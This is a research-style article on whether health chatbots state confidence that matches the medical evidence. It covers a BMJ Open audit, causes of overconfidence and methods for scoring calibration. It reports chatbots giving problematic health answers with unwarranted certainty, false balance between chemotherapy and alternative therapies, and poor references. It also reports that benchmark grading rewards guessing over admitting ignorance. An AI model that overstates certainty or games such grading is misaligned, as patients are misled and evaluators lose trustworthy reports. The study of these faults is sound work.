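Firming up may be more common on everyday questions that few researchers have studied. McNeil (2026) writes in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that chatbots almost never answer "we don't know" to questions such as whether magnesium helps people sleep. He founded Metafact, a company that checks health claims, so he has an interest in finding fault with chatbots. According to a study in *JAMA Network Open* quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), models make a similar mistake in diagnosis by settling on one possibility too early, whereas doctors keep several open and narrow them down.

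A single answer can be too cautious about one claim and too confident about another. An example is "The benefits of statins for older people are debated, but statins cause muscle pain and memory loss in many patients." This sentence hedges a well-supported benefit and presents two side effects as common, though blinded trials found little or no excess of either. Someone who scored the whole sentence for tone might find it moderately cautious and miss both mistakes, so a fair test has to score each claim separately.

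### The BMJ Open audit

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, April 2026) reports a test for faults of this kind in five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. In February 2025 the researchers asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five fields (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), which produced 250 answers. The questions resembled ones that people ask online, but the researchers designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. Closed questions offered a limited choice of replies, often including one that matched the scientific consensus, while open questions usually called for a list.

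Two experts in each field rated the answers against criteria set in advance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Health Tech World's *AI chatbots recommending chemo alternatives, study warns* (2026) describes "somewhat problematic" answers as largely accurate but incomplete, and "highly problematic" ones as substantially wrong and leaving a lot open to the user's interpretation.

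The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Overall quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The type of question mattered more, with open questions producing 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They may have tended to present weak evidence as firmer than it was, since much popular advice about diet and exercise has little evidence to support it, but the questions in those fields may instead have been harder.

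Some of the problematic answers used what the researchers called "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information" (quoted in Ticong, 2026, *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*). One question asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. According to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*, the chatbots warned that alternative treatments are unproven, but then gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets" the same consideration as chemotherapy. The warning was accurate, but the space they gave to each option created a false balance that a count of hedges would not detect.

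The researchers also found that the chatbots consistently answered "with confidence and certainty". Meta AI refused two questions, one on anabolic steroids and one on alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots refused none. The chatbots' references made their answers look better supported than they were. The median reference list scored 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

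BMJ Group describes "few caveats or disclaimers", but Ticong reports that the study counted advice to consult a professional in 179 of 250 answers (72%): 44 of Gemini's 50, 38 of DeepSeek's, 37 of Grok's, 32 of Meta AI's and 28 of ChatGPT's. Both descriptions can be true if most of the disclaimers were general ones. Advice to see a doctor does not show the reader which claim is doubtful, so a chatbot can include it and still sound certain of every claim it makes.

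The audit shows that both errors occurred, but not reliably how often they occur now. The researchers acknowledge that their deliberately difficult questions may have overstated the problem, and developers have since replaced the tested models. The ratings covered accuracy and completeness, so they don't measure how far the chatbots' confidence exceeded the evidence for particular claims.

### Where the errors come from

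Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame overconfidence partly on the way researchers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with any chance of answering correctly therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

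They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by guessing, so it does better to reply "I don't know". Under ordinary grading the same guess earns 0.8.

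Ordinary grading also does not reward models for expressing the right degree of confidence. If the correct option is B, "possibly B" and "certainly B" usually earn the same mark.

The arithmetic is proved, and anyone can check how the ten tests award points. But Kalai and colleagues did not test their argument that this grading keeps trained models overconfident. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically except for the penalty, then compare their confidence on questions neither had seen.

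Training on human preferences may add to the problem. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. Training therefore plausibly encourages a confident tone, but this evidence doesn't show that it explains the tone of the medical answers in the audit. Training on human preferences can also make answers more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

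Developers' caution about medical advice would push in the opposite direction, towards disclaimers and refusals. The evidence for this cause is circumstantial. Developers may have trained or instructed their models to add the 179 recommendations to see a professional, but the models could also have learned to add them from health websites, which carry similar advice. The two pressures together could explain why the audit found confident claims accompanied by a general disclaimer, though this is also conjecture.

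The text that models learn from may be another cause of false balance. BMJ Group notes that it includes question-and-answer forums and social media. When people argue about a topic a lot, they produce many posts in which both sides sound sure, even if the research clearly supports one side. The audit did not test this explanation, and the chatbots' relatively good answers on vaccines are some evidence against it, since vaccines are among the most argued-over topics in medicine.

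### The case for hedging

The best argument for hedging is that a chatbot usually has very little information about the person asking. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a study in which four chatbots, among other failures, suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A doctor who knew that the patient was 68 and had narrowed arteries would have given a more cautious answer, and so would a chatbot that hedged.

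If a user leaves out information that matters, the chatbot can ask for it or say how the answer depends on it. For heartburn, it could list the symptoms and past illnesses that would make an urgent check necessary. For statins, it could explain that diabetes would strengthen the case for taking one and that frailty would make the benefit less certain. It doesn't need to weaken what it says about the trials, because STAREE's reliability doesn't depend on who is asking.

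Models also don't reliably hedge more when information is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked a detail needed to identify what they were about. When models answered these questions anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Models stated what they were assuming or mentioned the gap before answering in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

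Another argument for hedging is that some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose telling someone with a heart attack that they have heartburn is 100 times worse than sending someone with heartburn to a clinic. By the same reasoning as for the umbrella, the visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heart attack exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the chance is 5%, a chatbot can say that the pain is probably harmless but that 5% is high enough to need an urgent check. The harm a missed heart attack could do justifies cautious advice, but it doesn't change the probability. If the chatbot instead calls a heart attack "quite possible" to be safe, the reader can't tell a 5% risk from a 40% one.

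Vague answers can also do harm. A parent who reads that experts disagree about vaccines and autism may delay a vaccination. A chatbot that hedged about the benefits of statins could lead people to stop taking them, as many in Britain did after the exaggerated reports of side effects. A developer can't make a model safe just by making all of its answers more tentative, because on some questions a tentative answer is more dangerous than a firm one.

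Hedging is easier to defend when a model has no sound basis for any probability, as with an untested combination of drugs. Even then, "no trial has tested these two drugs together" is more useful to a patient than "these drugs may interact", because a pharmacist can follow up on it.

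## How can stated confidence be checked against the medical literature?

A tester can check a model's stated confidence in five steps: split its answers into single claims, choose a reference label for each claim, get the model's confidence in each claim, score the results and examine the errors. Choosing the labels is the hardest step because the medical literature records what researchers concluded and how sure they were, and new trials sometimes overturn those conclusions.

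### Splitting answers into claims

An answer can contain both right and wrong claims, so the tester has to score each claim separately. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a second language model break each answer into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim had to make sense on its own, with pronouns replaced by what they referred to. For example, "It also lowers their risk of stroke" might become "Atorvastatin lowers the risk of stroke in healthy people over 70".

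A medical claim has to specify the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. A tester should turn "statins may prevent strokes" into the claim "statins prevent strokes" and record "may" as the stated confidence. If "may" stays in the claim, the claim is true almost regardless of what the trials find, and a model that gives vague answers will be marked correct almost every time. The tester leaves out value judgements, such as "a daily pill is worth it", because they can't be labelled true or false.

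The splitting model can also change the meaning, for example by dropping "healthy", so the tested model loses marks for something it never claimed. When Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) split statements from a US climate assessment for *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, an expert on the team guarded against this by reviewing all 770 claims against the originals.

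The test set needs false claims as well as true ones, or a model that labels every claim true will score well. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, made false claims by reversing the direction of results that trials had reported. The resulting set has 6,962 true and 6,962 false claims in the same style, so a model could not use style to tell them apart.

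### Choosing reference labels

| Reference label | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and grade of a systematic review | Whether the model agrees with a careful reading of the trials, outcome by outcome | Whether that reading is correct, or whether the model merely remembered it |
| Official recommendation grade | Whether the model agrees with a panel about what doctors should offer | How strong the evidence is, separately from the size of the benefit |
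| Result of a trial published after the model's training data end | Whether the model's confidence held up on a question that was still open | How well the model judges questions that nobody is testing |

Systematic reviews supply the most labels. When a review finds with high certainty that a treatment works, a tester can reasonably label that claim true. When the certainty is low, the review doesn't establish whether the claim is true or false, but the tester can still ask the model to predict the review's certainty grade. This tests the model's knowledge of the evidence rather than its confidence that the treatment works. Keeping only the settled claims gives cleaner labels but excludes most of the contested questions.

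The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, gives preventive services letter grades. These are hard to check stated confidence against because each grade combines the panel's certainty about the net benefit with the size of that benefit. A grade of A means high certainty of a substantial benefit. A grade of B can mean high certainty of a moderate benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate or substantial one. A grade of C means at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small, and a D means moderate or high certainty that there is no benefit or that the harms outweigh the benefits. The panel issues an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient.

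Tayebi Arasteh needed one scale for claims from several sources, so the study translated the USPSTF grades A, B and C as high, moderate and low evidence, and both D and I as very low. This can confuse the size of a benefit with the certainty of the evidence. The USPSTF's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) covers people aged 40 to 75 who have a risk factor such as smoking or high blood pressure. It gives statins a B for those with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%, and a C for those between 7.5% and 10%. The panel was moderately certain in both cases and only the size of the benefit differed, yet the translation turns the C into "low" evidence. Merging D with I is a bigger problem for calibration, because the claim that a service does more good than harm deserves a confidence near zero if the service has a D, but could easily be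 true if it has an I statement.

A letter grade can also change without new evidence, because the panel considers changes in its methods and in how society values particular outcomes. Certainty about net benefit also depends partly on values. *Defining Certainty of Net Benefit* bases it on how important each outcome is and how much that importance varies, as well as on the trial estimates.

Trials that report after a model's training data end, such as STAREE, come closest to a real test of its stated confidence. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force judged the evidence insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms of starting statins at 76 or over. The only trial it reviewed with an average age of 75, PROSPER, had found a 6% lower risk of cardiovascular events in people without earlier disease, with an interval from 22% lower to 14% higher. Trials mostly in younger people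 had found a 28% reduction, and the relative benefit did not appear to vary with age, though data on the oldest were sparse. A model trained before August 2026 had to weigh these findings against each other. STAREE then found fewer first cardiovascular events among people taking atorvastatin, so a model that had given that result a probability of 80% scores better than one that had given it 50%.

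STAREE resolved only part of the question. A tester who labelled "statins prolong disability-free life" false would be treating an inconclusive result as a negative one. The tester could instead drop the claim, or ask the model before the results came out how likely STAREE was to report a significant improvement. That question has a definite answer, since STAREE reported no significant improvement, but the answer depends on the trial's size and how many participants stop taking their pills, as well as on the drug's effect. STAREE also doesn't fully answer the USPSTF's question, because it enrolled people aged 70 and over and excluded those with diabetes.

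Such labels are scarce, and a single trial can be wrong. Researchers also tend to run large trials on treatments that already look promising, so a good record on these trials may not carry over to questions such as whether magnesium helps people sleep.

### Why a grade is not a probability

A certainty grade describes how far to trust the evidence on a question, while a probability also has to reflect which answer the evidence favours. If low-certainty evidence always meant a probability of 34%, the claim that probiotics shorten children's diarrhoea would get 34%, because the evidence on it is of low certainty. The claim that they do not shorten it rests on the same evidence, so it would get 34% too, but the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

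The 34% comes from a survey by Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015), *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*. It asked 244 people who produce or use systematic reviews for the minimum likelihood that a treatment effect would stay substantially the same as new studies appeared. Their answers were 86% for high-grade evidence, 61% for moderate and 34% for low, and the researchers had fixed very low at 0%. These are probabilities that the estimated size of an effect is stable. If a drug seems to prevent 30 deaths per 1,000 patients and later trials put the figure at 10, the estimate was unstable, but it was still true that the drug prevents deaths.

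In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), Gartlehner and a partly different team then tested whether graded estimates are as stable as people expect. Because nobody can observe a treatment's true effect, they used the estimate from a large body of trials instead. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomised trials, and pooled only the earliest trials in each, such as the first four and then the first six. This gave 160 snapshots of what reviewers would have seen at the time. Two of thirteen professional reviewers graded each snapshot without knowing the final results. The team counted an estimate as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed, and they tried three definitions of "similar".

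In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2016), high-grade estimates were stable 71% to 76% of the time, depending on how stability was defined. Estimates in the lowest grade were stable 54% of the time on the strictest definition, though the researchers had expected at most 33% based on the survey. The grades scored only 0.56 to 0.58 at distinguishing stable estimates from unstable ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Two reviewers who graded the same snapshot agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 where 1 is perfect agreement, so a model could miss the "correct" grade about as often as a professional does.

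The result for high grades is weaker than it looks because only 17 snapshots had a high grade. Three more stable estimates would have raised the share from 71% to 88%. Every snapshot came from a line of research that ended in a high grade, which leaves out weak findings that never attracted many more trials. Each final estimate also included the early trials, which pulls the early and final estimates closer together. These last two features probably make weak evidence look more stable than it usually is.

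In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024) followed 150 Cochrane reviews, which they had not selected by final grade, through updates that added new data. They checked whether each result kept its direction and level of statistical significance.

| Grade | Stable estimates that the survey implied | Gartlehner's snapshots | Djulbegovic's updated reviews |
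|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% or more | 71% to 76% | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Moderate | 61% to 85% | As expected | 76% |
| Low | 34% to 60% | More than expected | 65% |
| Very low | 0% to 33% | 54% on the strictest definition | 75% |

High-certainty evidence held up very well in the updated reviews, but the rates for moderate, low and very low certainty did not follow the order of the grades. A very-low-certainty result can count as holding up if it remains inconclusive, so the 75% rate for that grade does not mean that the treatment has a 75% chance of working.

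A tester therefore has no good reason to mark a model down for giving a claim 75% when the evidence is graded moderate and the survey figure is 61%. Grades can still be used for looser checks. A model's confidence should usually be closer to 0% or 100% where the evidence is of high certainty than where it is of lower certainty, and a model asked to name the grade should name the right one or one close to it. Anyone who converts grades to percentages should repeat the scoring with other plausible conversions to see whether the result depends on the choice.

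### Obtaining the model's confidence

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) includes a prompt for a single number between 0 and 1, with an explanation of what each end means. That number is the probability that the model could answer correctly without more information, not the probability that a claim is true. A model could give a 99% probability that it would correctly answer whether vaccines cause autism, and a 1% probability that they do. The prompt therefore has to specify which probability the model should give.

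Some models don't reveal their token probabilities, and for these Abbasli and colleagues used a 14-level scale of how decisive the wording was, which they converted to numbers. They could also count how often a claim turned up when they asked the same question repeatedly. Their formula for combining the two is

confidence = *α* × *f* + (1 − *α*) × *v*

where *f* is the share of answers that contain the claim, *v* is the confidence from checking the claim separately, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1 that they set on other questions. If a claim appears in 6 of 10 answers, the check gives 0.9 and *α* is 0.5, the combined confidence is 0.75. Repetition is evidence of consistency only, since a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it ten times out of ten.

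For models whose token probabilities are available, Koneru and colleagues listed the possible confidence levels as options A to D and computed the probability of each letter. This gives a probability for each confidence level without relying on the model to state a number.

These numbers may not match the wording that users see. A model might give a figure of 60% when a tester asks for one but write "statins clearly help" in its ordinary answer, so a test of what users receive has to score the ordinary answers too. Testers should ask each question in a new conversation and in neutral wording, because their phrasing may otherwise affect the result.

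### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model gives one of three levels of confidence to each of 50 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Claims that hold | Share that hold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots these groups, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of each group that holds true on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here two of the three points lie below it, which indicates overconfidence.

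Calibration error, which papers usually call expected calibration error or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of claims in group *k*, *N* is the total, *c*ₖ is the average stated confidence in the group and *a*ₖ is the share that hold. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 points. When a model uses many different numbers, the tester has to sort them into ranges, often ten, and other ranges can give a different error.

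The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of claim *i* and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if not. Lower is better. An 80% claim costs 0.04 if it holds and 0.64 if it fails. The 50 claims average 0.173. A forecaster who gave every claim 76%, the overall share that hold, would score 0.182, so this model is only slightly more useful than the base rate.

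The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns to a claim. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.21, reporting 80% gives 0.22 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Calibration error lacks this property, as the example of the three forecasters in the first section shows.

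| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, who always states 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| Ben, calibrated and informative | 0 | 0.160 |
| Carla, informative but overconfident | 0.295 | 0.258 |

The Brier score distinguishes Anna from Ben, which calibration error can't do. But it ranks Carla slightly behind Anna, even though Carla's numbers would be as good as Ben's after correction, so testers need a separate measure of discrimination. Calibration error and the Brier score can also move in opposite directions. On trivia questions, one of Abbasli and colleagues' methods cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.090 to 0.006 but worsened its Brier score from 0.163 to 0.208.

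Evidence grades come in order, so mistaking "high" for "very low" is worse than mistaking it for "moderate". The ranked probability score, which Koneru and colleagues use, takes account of this:

ranked probability score = (*P*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*P*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*P*ₖ₋₁ − *O*ₖ₋₁)²

There are *k* grades, ordered here from high down to very low. Each *P* is the total probability the model gives to a grade and all those before it, and each *O* is 1 if the correct grade is among them and 0 if not. Suppose the correct grade is high and two models each give it 20%. One puts the other 80% on moderate, so its running totals are 0.2, 1 and 1, and it scores 0.64. The other puts 80% on very low, so its totals are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and it scores 1.92. A Brier score summed over the four grades would be 1.28 for both. With only two categories, the ranked probability score equals the Brier score for a single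 claim.

### How many claims a test needs

In the example, 14 of the 20 claims at 80% held, when a calibrated model would average 16. That looks like overconfidence, but chance alone makes the share vary. Its standard error, the typical size of such variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

or about 9 points. The shortfall of 10 points is hardly larger than that, and a perfectly calibrated model would do this badly or worse about one time in five. The result proves little.

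For a margin of 10 points either way at the usual 95% level, the number of claims is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

A margin of 5 points takes about 246 claims, four times the 61 needed for a margin of 10 points. These figures are for one level of confidence, so a test of five levels may need several hundred claims. A sample of 61 is also too small to catch a 10-point fault reliably. If only 70% of a model's "80%" claims are true, the observed share will fall outside the margin only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 137 claims.

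Small samples also inflate calibration error, because the formula counts gaps in both directions as error. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 80% confidence to each of 20 claims will on average show a gap of about 7 points between its confidence and its accuracy. A published error of 6 points from a test of that size is therefore not evidence of poor calibration.

All of this assumes the claims are independent, but medical claims often come from the same trial. STAREE alone could supply labels for cardiovascular events, heart attacks and artery procedures, but cardiovascular events include the other two. Suppose 60 claims come from 15 trials, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same trial. They carry only as much information as 60 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 24 independent claims. A tester can account for this by using one claim per trial or by calculating the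 margin of error from the variation between trials.

### Examining the errors

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when claims are scored together. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 20 claims about benefits and 20 claims about side effects. If 12 of the benefit claims and all of the side-effect claims hold, then 32 of the 40 hold, or 80%, and the reliability diagram looks perfect. But the model is overconfident about benefits by 20 percentage points and underconfident about side effects by the same amount, which a tester would find only by scoring the two kinds of claim separately.

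The claims most worth reading individually are those to which the model gave high confidence but which were marked wrong. Sometimes the label is wrong or the claim's meaning changed when the text was split. In other cases the model has learned a common mistake. Abbasli and colleagues found that their method did badly on questions built around misconceptions, where GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for a simpler rescaling of its confidence. The model stated the misconception fluently and then endorsed it when checking its own claim, so errors of this kind need to be checked against outside evidence.

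Practices that doctors trusted until trials overturned them are useful hard cases because their reputation is misleading. Tayebi Arasteh included 395 of them. However, in the study's high-evidence group, every false claim was one of these reversals and every true claim came from a list of public-health findings. A program could have told the true claims from the false by the style of their source, so the study also tested claims from a single source.

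If the training data contain the answer, a high score may reflect memorisation. That isn't a problem for users, since a model can give a good answer by drawing on a good review, but the score is then poor evidence of how the model handles questions that no review has settled. To test judgement, the tester should turn off web search and use results that appeared after the training data end. STAREE has a clear release date because its investigators presented and published the results on the same day, according to the European Society of Cardiology. Other trials may release early findings at conferences, so it helps to ask the model about a trial before counting the result as new.

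Testers who rely on an outdated label can mark down the better answer. Cochrane (2024) warns that reviews that leave out recent evidence risk misleading the people who rely on them. A tester using the USPSTF's 2022 statement on people over 75 would mark a model as overconfident for taking the later STAREE trial into account. Testers therefore need to date every label and search for later trials.

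Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer agrees with the label, since people can't read thousands of answers. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* does this for medical diagnoses, prompting the judge to act as an expert physician, explain its reasoning briefly and give a 1 or a 0. Using the same judge for every method makes comparisons fairer, but its judgements can still be wrong. Suppose 80% of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence are right, and the judge rejects a tenth of the right ones and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones. The share marked right is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so a calibrated model looks 6 points overconfident. A judge trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes as the tested model and so accept its worst errors. Clinicians can grade a random sample of the same answers to estimate the judge's error rates, which the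 tester can then use to correct the score.

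## Do models state how strong the medical evidence is?

Models probably don't state the strength of medical evidence reliably, at least when someone simply asks for a grade. In June 2026 Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 language models to grade the evidence behind thousands of clinical claims, and their grades were almost unrelated to the reference labels. Most of those labels are poor, which weakens the result. Studies of medical exam questions have better labels, but they measure how sure a model is of its answer, not how strong the evidence is.

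### The evidence-grade study

The study collected 45,134 claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of them are graded high, moderate, low or very low. All 22 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internal workings. They have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Twelve are general models such as Llama and Qwen, six had extra training on medical text, and four in step-by-step reasoning.

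Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to choose one of the four grades for the strength of evidence behind a claim, first without examples and then with eight. Tayebi Arasteh also tried to read the grade from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Earlier research had found that activations often reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's answers do not reliably do so, and the same might hold for evidence strength.

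The method has four steps:

1. The model processes one claim, and the researcher records its activations at the last token. Each layer of the model, or stage of its computation, gives one long list of numbers, *h*.
2. A separate program, called a linear estimator, learns from 14,425 graded claims how much weight to give each number in *h*.
3. The researcher tries every layer on another 3,093 claims and keeps the one that works best.
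4. The estimator predicts the grades of a final 3,093 claims that it has not seen.

The estimator calculates the probability of each grade *k* as

P(*k*) = exp(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

where *w*ₖ is the list of weights for that grade, *b*ₖ is a constant, and the sum runs over all four grades. It can only add up weighted activations, so it does no complicated reasoning of its own. The language model does not change at any point.

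The table gives the median across models. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted grades put the claims in the same order as the labels, and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Correct grades | Rank correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimator | 47% | 0.37 |
| Model's stated grade, no examples | 22% | −0.03 |
| Model's stated grade, eight examples | 22% | 0.08 |
| Picking one of the four at random | 25% | 0 |
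| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | None, since the answer never varies |

The last row is not in the study, but it follows from the test set, in which 1,501 of the 3,093 claims are labelled "low". A program that answered "low" to every claim would get more grades right than most of the estimators, so the percentages depend heavily on how often a model answers "low". Tayebi Arasteh excluded any model that gave the same grade in more than 80% of its answers, which would have ruled out such a program.

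The correlations are better evidence because constant answers can't inflate them. They show that the estimator's output contained some information about the strength of the medical evidence, while the stated grades contained almost none. The estimator's discrimination, averaged over the four grades, was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### What the estimator picked up

The estimator was mostly picking up wording. Tayebi Arasteh built a simple program that counts words and fragments of words, without any language model, and its discrimination was 0.79. Adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. The best activations came from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be odd if the estimator were detecting medical understanding.

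The signal also failed to carry over to new material. The labels come from three main grading schemes: the USPSTF's letter grades, the findings of a similar US panel on community health programmes, and an automatic ranking of trials. An estimator trained on two of these scored 0.52 on the third. On clinical topics it had not seen, the median was 0.58, but single topics ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The perfect score is little evidence that the models understand heart disease, because scores that high arose where a topic's claims came from one source with its own pattern of grades, so recognising the source was enough.

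The study also reports that activations represent evidence strength separately from truth. It tested this on a special set of claims in which almost all the low-grade ones came from one source and the high-grade ones from others. The estimator told the grades apart almost perfectly, but probably by recognizing their sources, so the test does little to show that activations represent evidence strength.

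### Problems with the labels

About 96% of the graded claims (19,870) come from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically extracts findings from trial reports. Its software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and labelled the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. A quarter of the trials were therefore labelled very low however good they were. Most had scored well, and a fixed cut-off would have put nearly all of them in one grade.

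Unlike a GRADE rating, a Trialstreamer label reflects only one kind of flaw in one trial. The models also saw only the trial's finding. One finding, which the study lightly edited, was that polished surfaces were "insignificantly" rougher than glazed ones. Nobody could tell from that sentence how well the researchers had run the trial, so getting the grade wrong hardly shows that a model is bad at judging evidence.

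The other labels have problems too. Some of the USPSTF "claims" are topics rather than statements, such as "Screening for genital herpes infection". The study converted the panel's C grade for statins in primary prevention to "low", but its version of the claim omits the ten-year risk on which that grade depends.

Of the 513 high-grade claims, 395 come from overturned medical practices. The study prints one of these in full, about lockable boxes for storing pesticides in rural Sri Lanka. It is labelled "high" and "false" because it is supposed to state what people believed before a trial proved them wrong. But the text describes the trial, reports that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning and calls this a reversal. A model that graded the text as written would be grading a different claim from the one the label applies to.

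The study still gives users a reason not to trust a grade just because a model states it. Even after eight examples, these models' answers barely tracked a rough measure of trial quality that simple word counts could partly predict. The study does not establish that models contain information about how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that other prompts or extra training might narrow the gap, and the study left out closed commercial models, including the strongest ones. A fairer test would use the grades in Cochrane reviews and describe the patients and the comparison.

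### Confidence in exam answers

Exam questions have agreed answers, so their labels are much cleaner. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to choose a letter and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the chosen letter. If a model gives B a probability of 55% and C 40%, it answers B, but the 55% is a sign of doubt even if the model states a confidence of 95.

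The models got between 56.5% and 89% of the questions right, but their typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100. GPT-3.5 stated a confidence of at least 98 for 91% of its wrong answers. Stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination from 0.51 to 0.70 depending on the model. Token probabilities separated them better for every model, with discrimination from 0.71 to 0.87. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was right 98% of the time when its token probability was close to 100% and 66% of the time when it was lower.

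Token probabilities are harder to use outside multiple-choice tests. A written answer about statins contains hundreds of tokens, and many of their probabilities reflect the choice of wording. Token probabilities are also harder to use with models that reason before answering, which may reach an answer many steps before they write its letter.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 12 models tested on 1,965 questions. Average stated confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, a gap too small to help a doctor decide which answers to check.

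### Newer models

Models have since improved, though unevenly. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested the more recent GPT-6 Sol on several sets of questions.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
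|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam, 20 specialties | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | Exam, 20 specialties | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | Exam, 20 specialties | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | Exam, 20 specialties | 85.7% | 12.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | Exam, some with no right option | 82.7% | 14.6 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | Difficult diagnoses | 82.4% | 8.4 points |

GPT-6 Sol's figures do not show that it is worse than GPT-5, because its exam was designed to catch overconfidence. The correct choice for 162 of the 1,373 questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of them. Its average stated confidence on the whole exam was 97%. Its discrimination was 0.80, well above what Bentegeac and colleagues found for stated confidence in older models, although those models answered different questions. GPT-6 Sol is therefore like Carla in the first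 section, in that its stated confidence is too high but still separates its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well.

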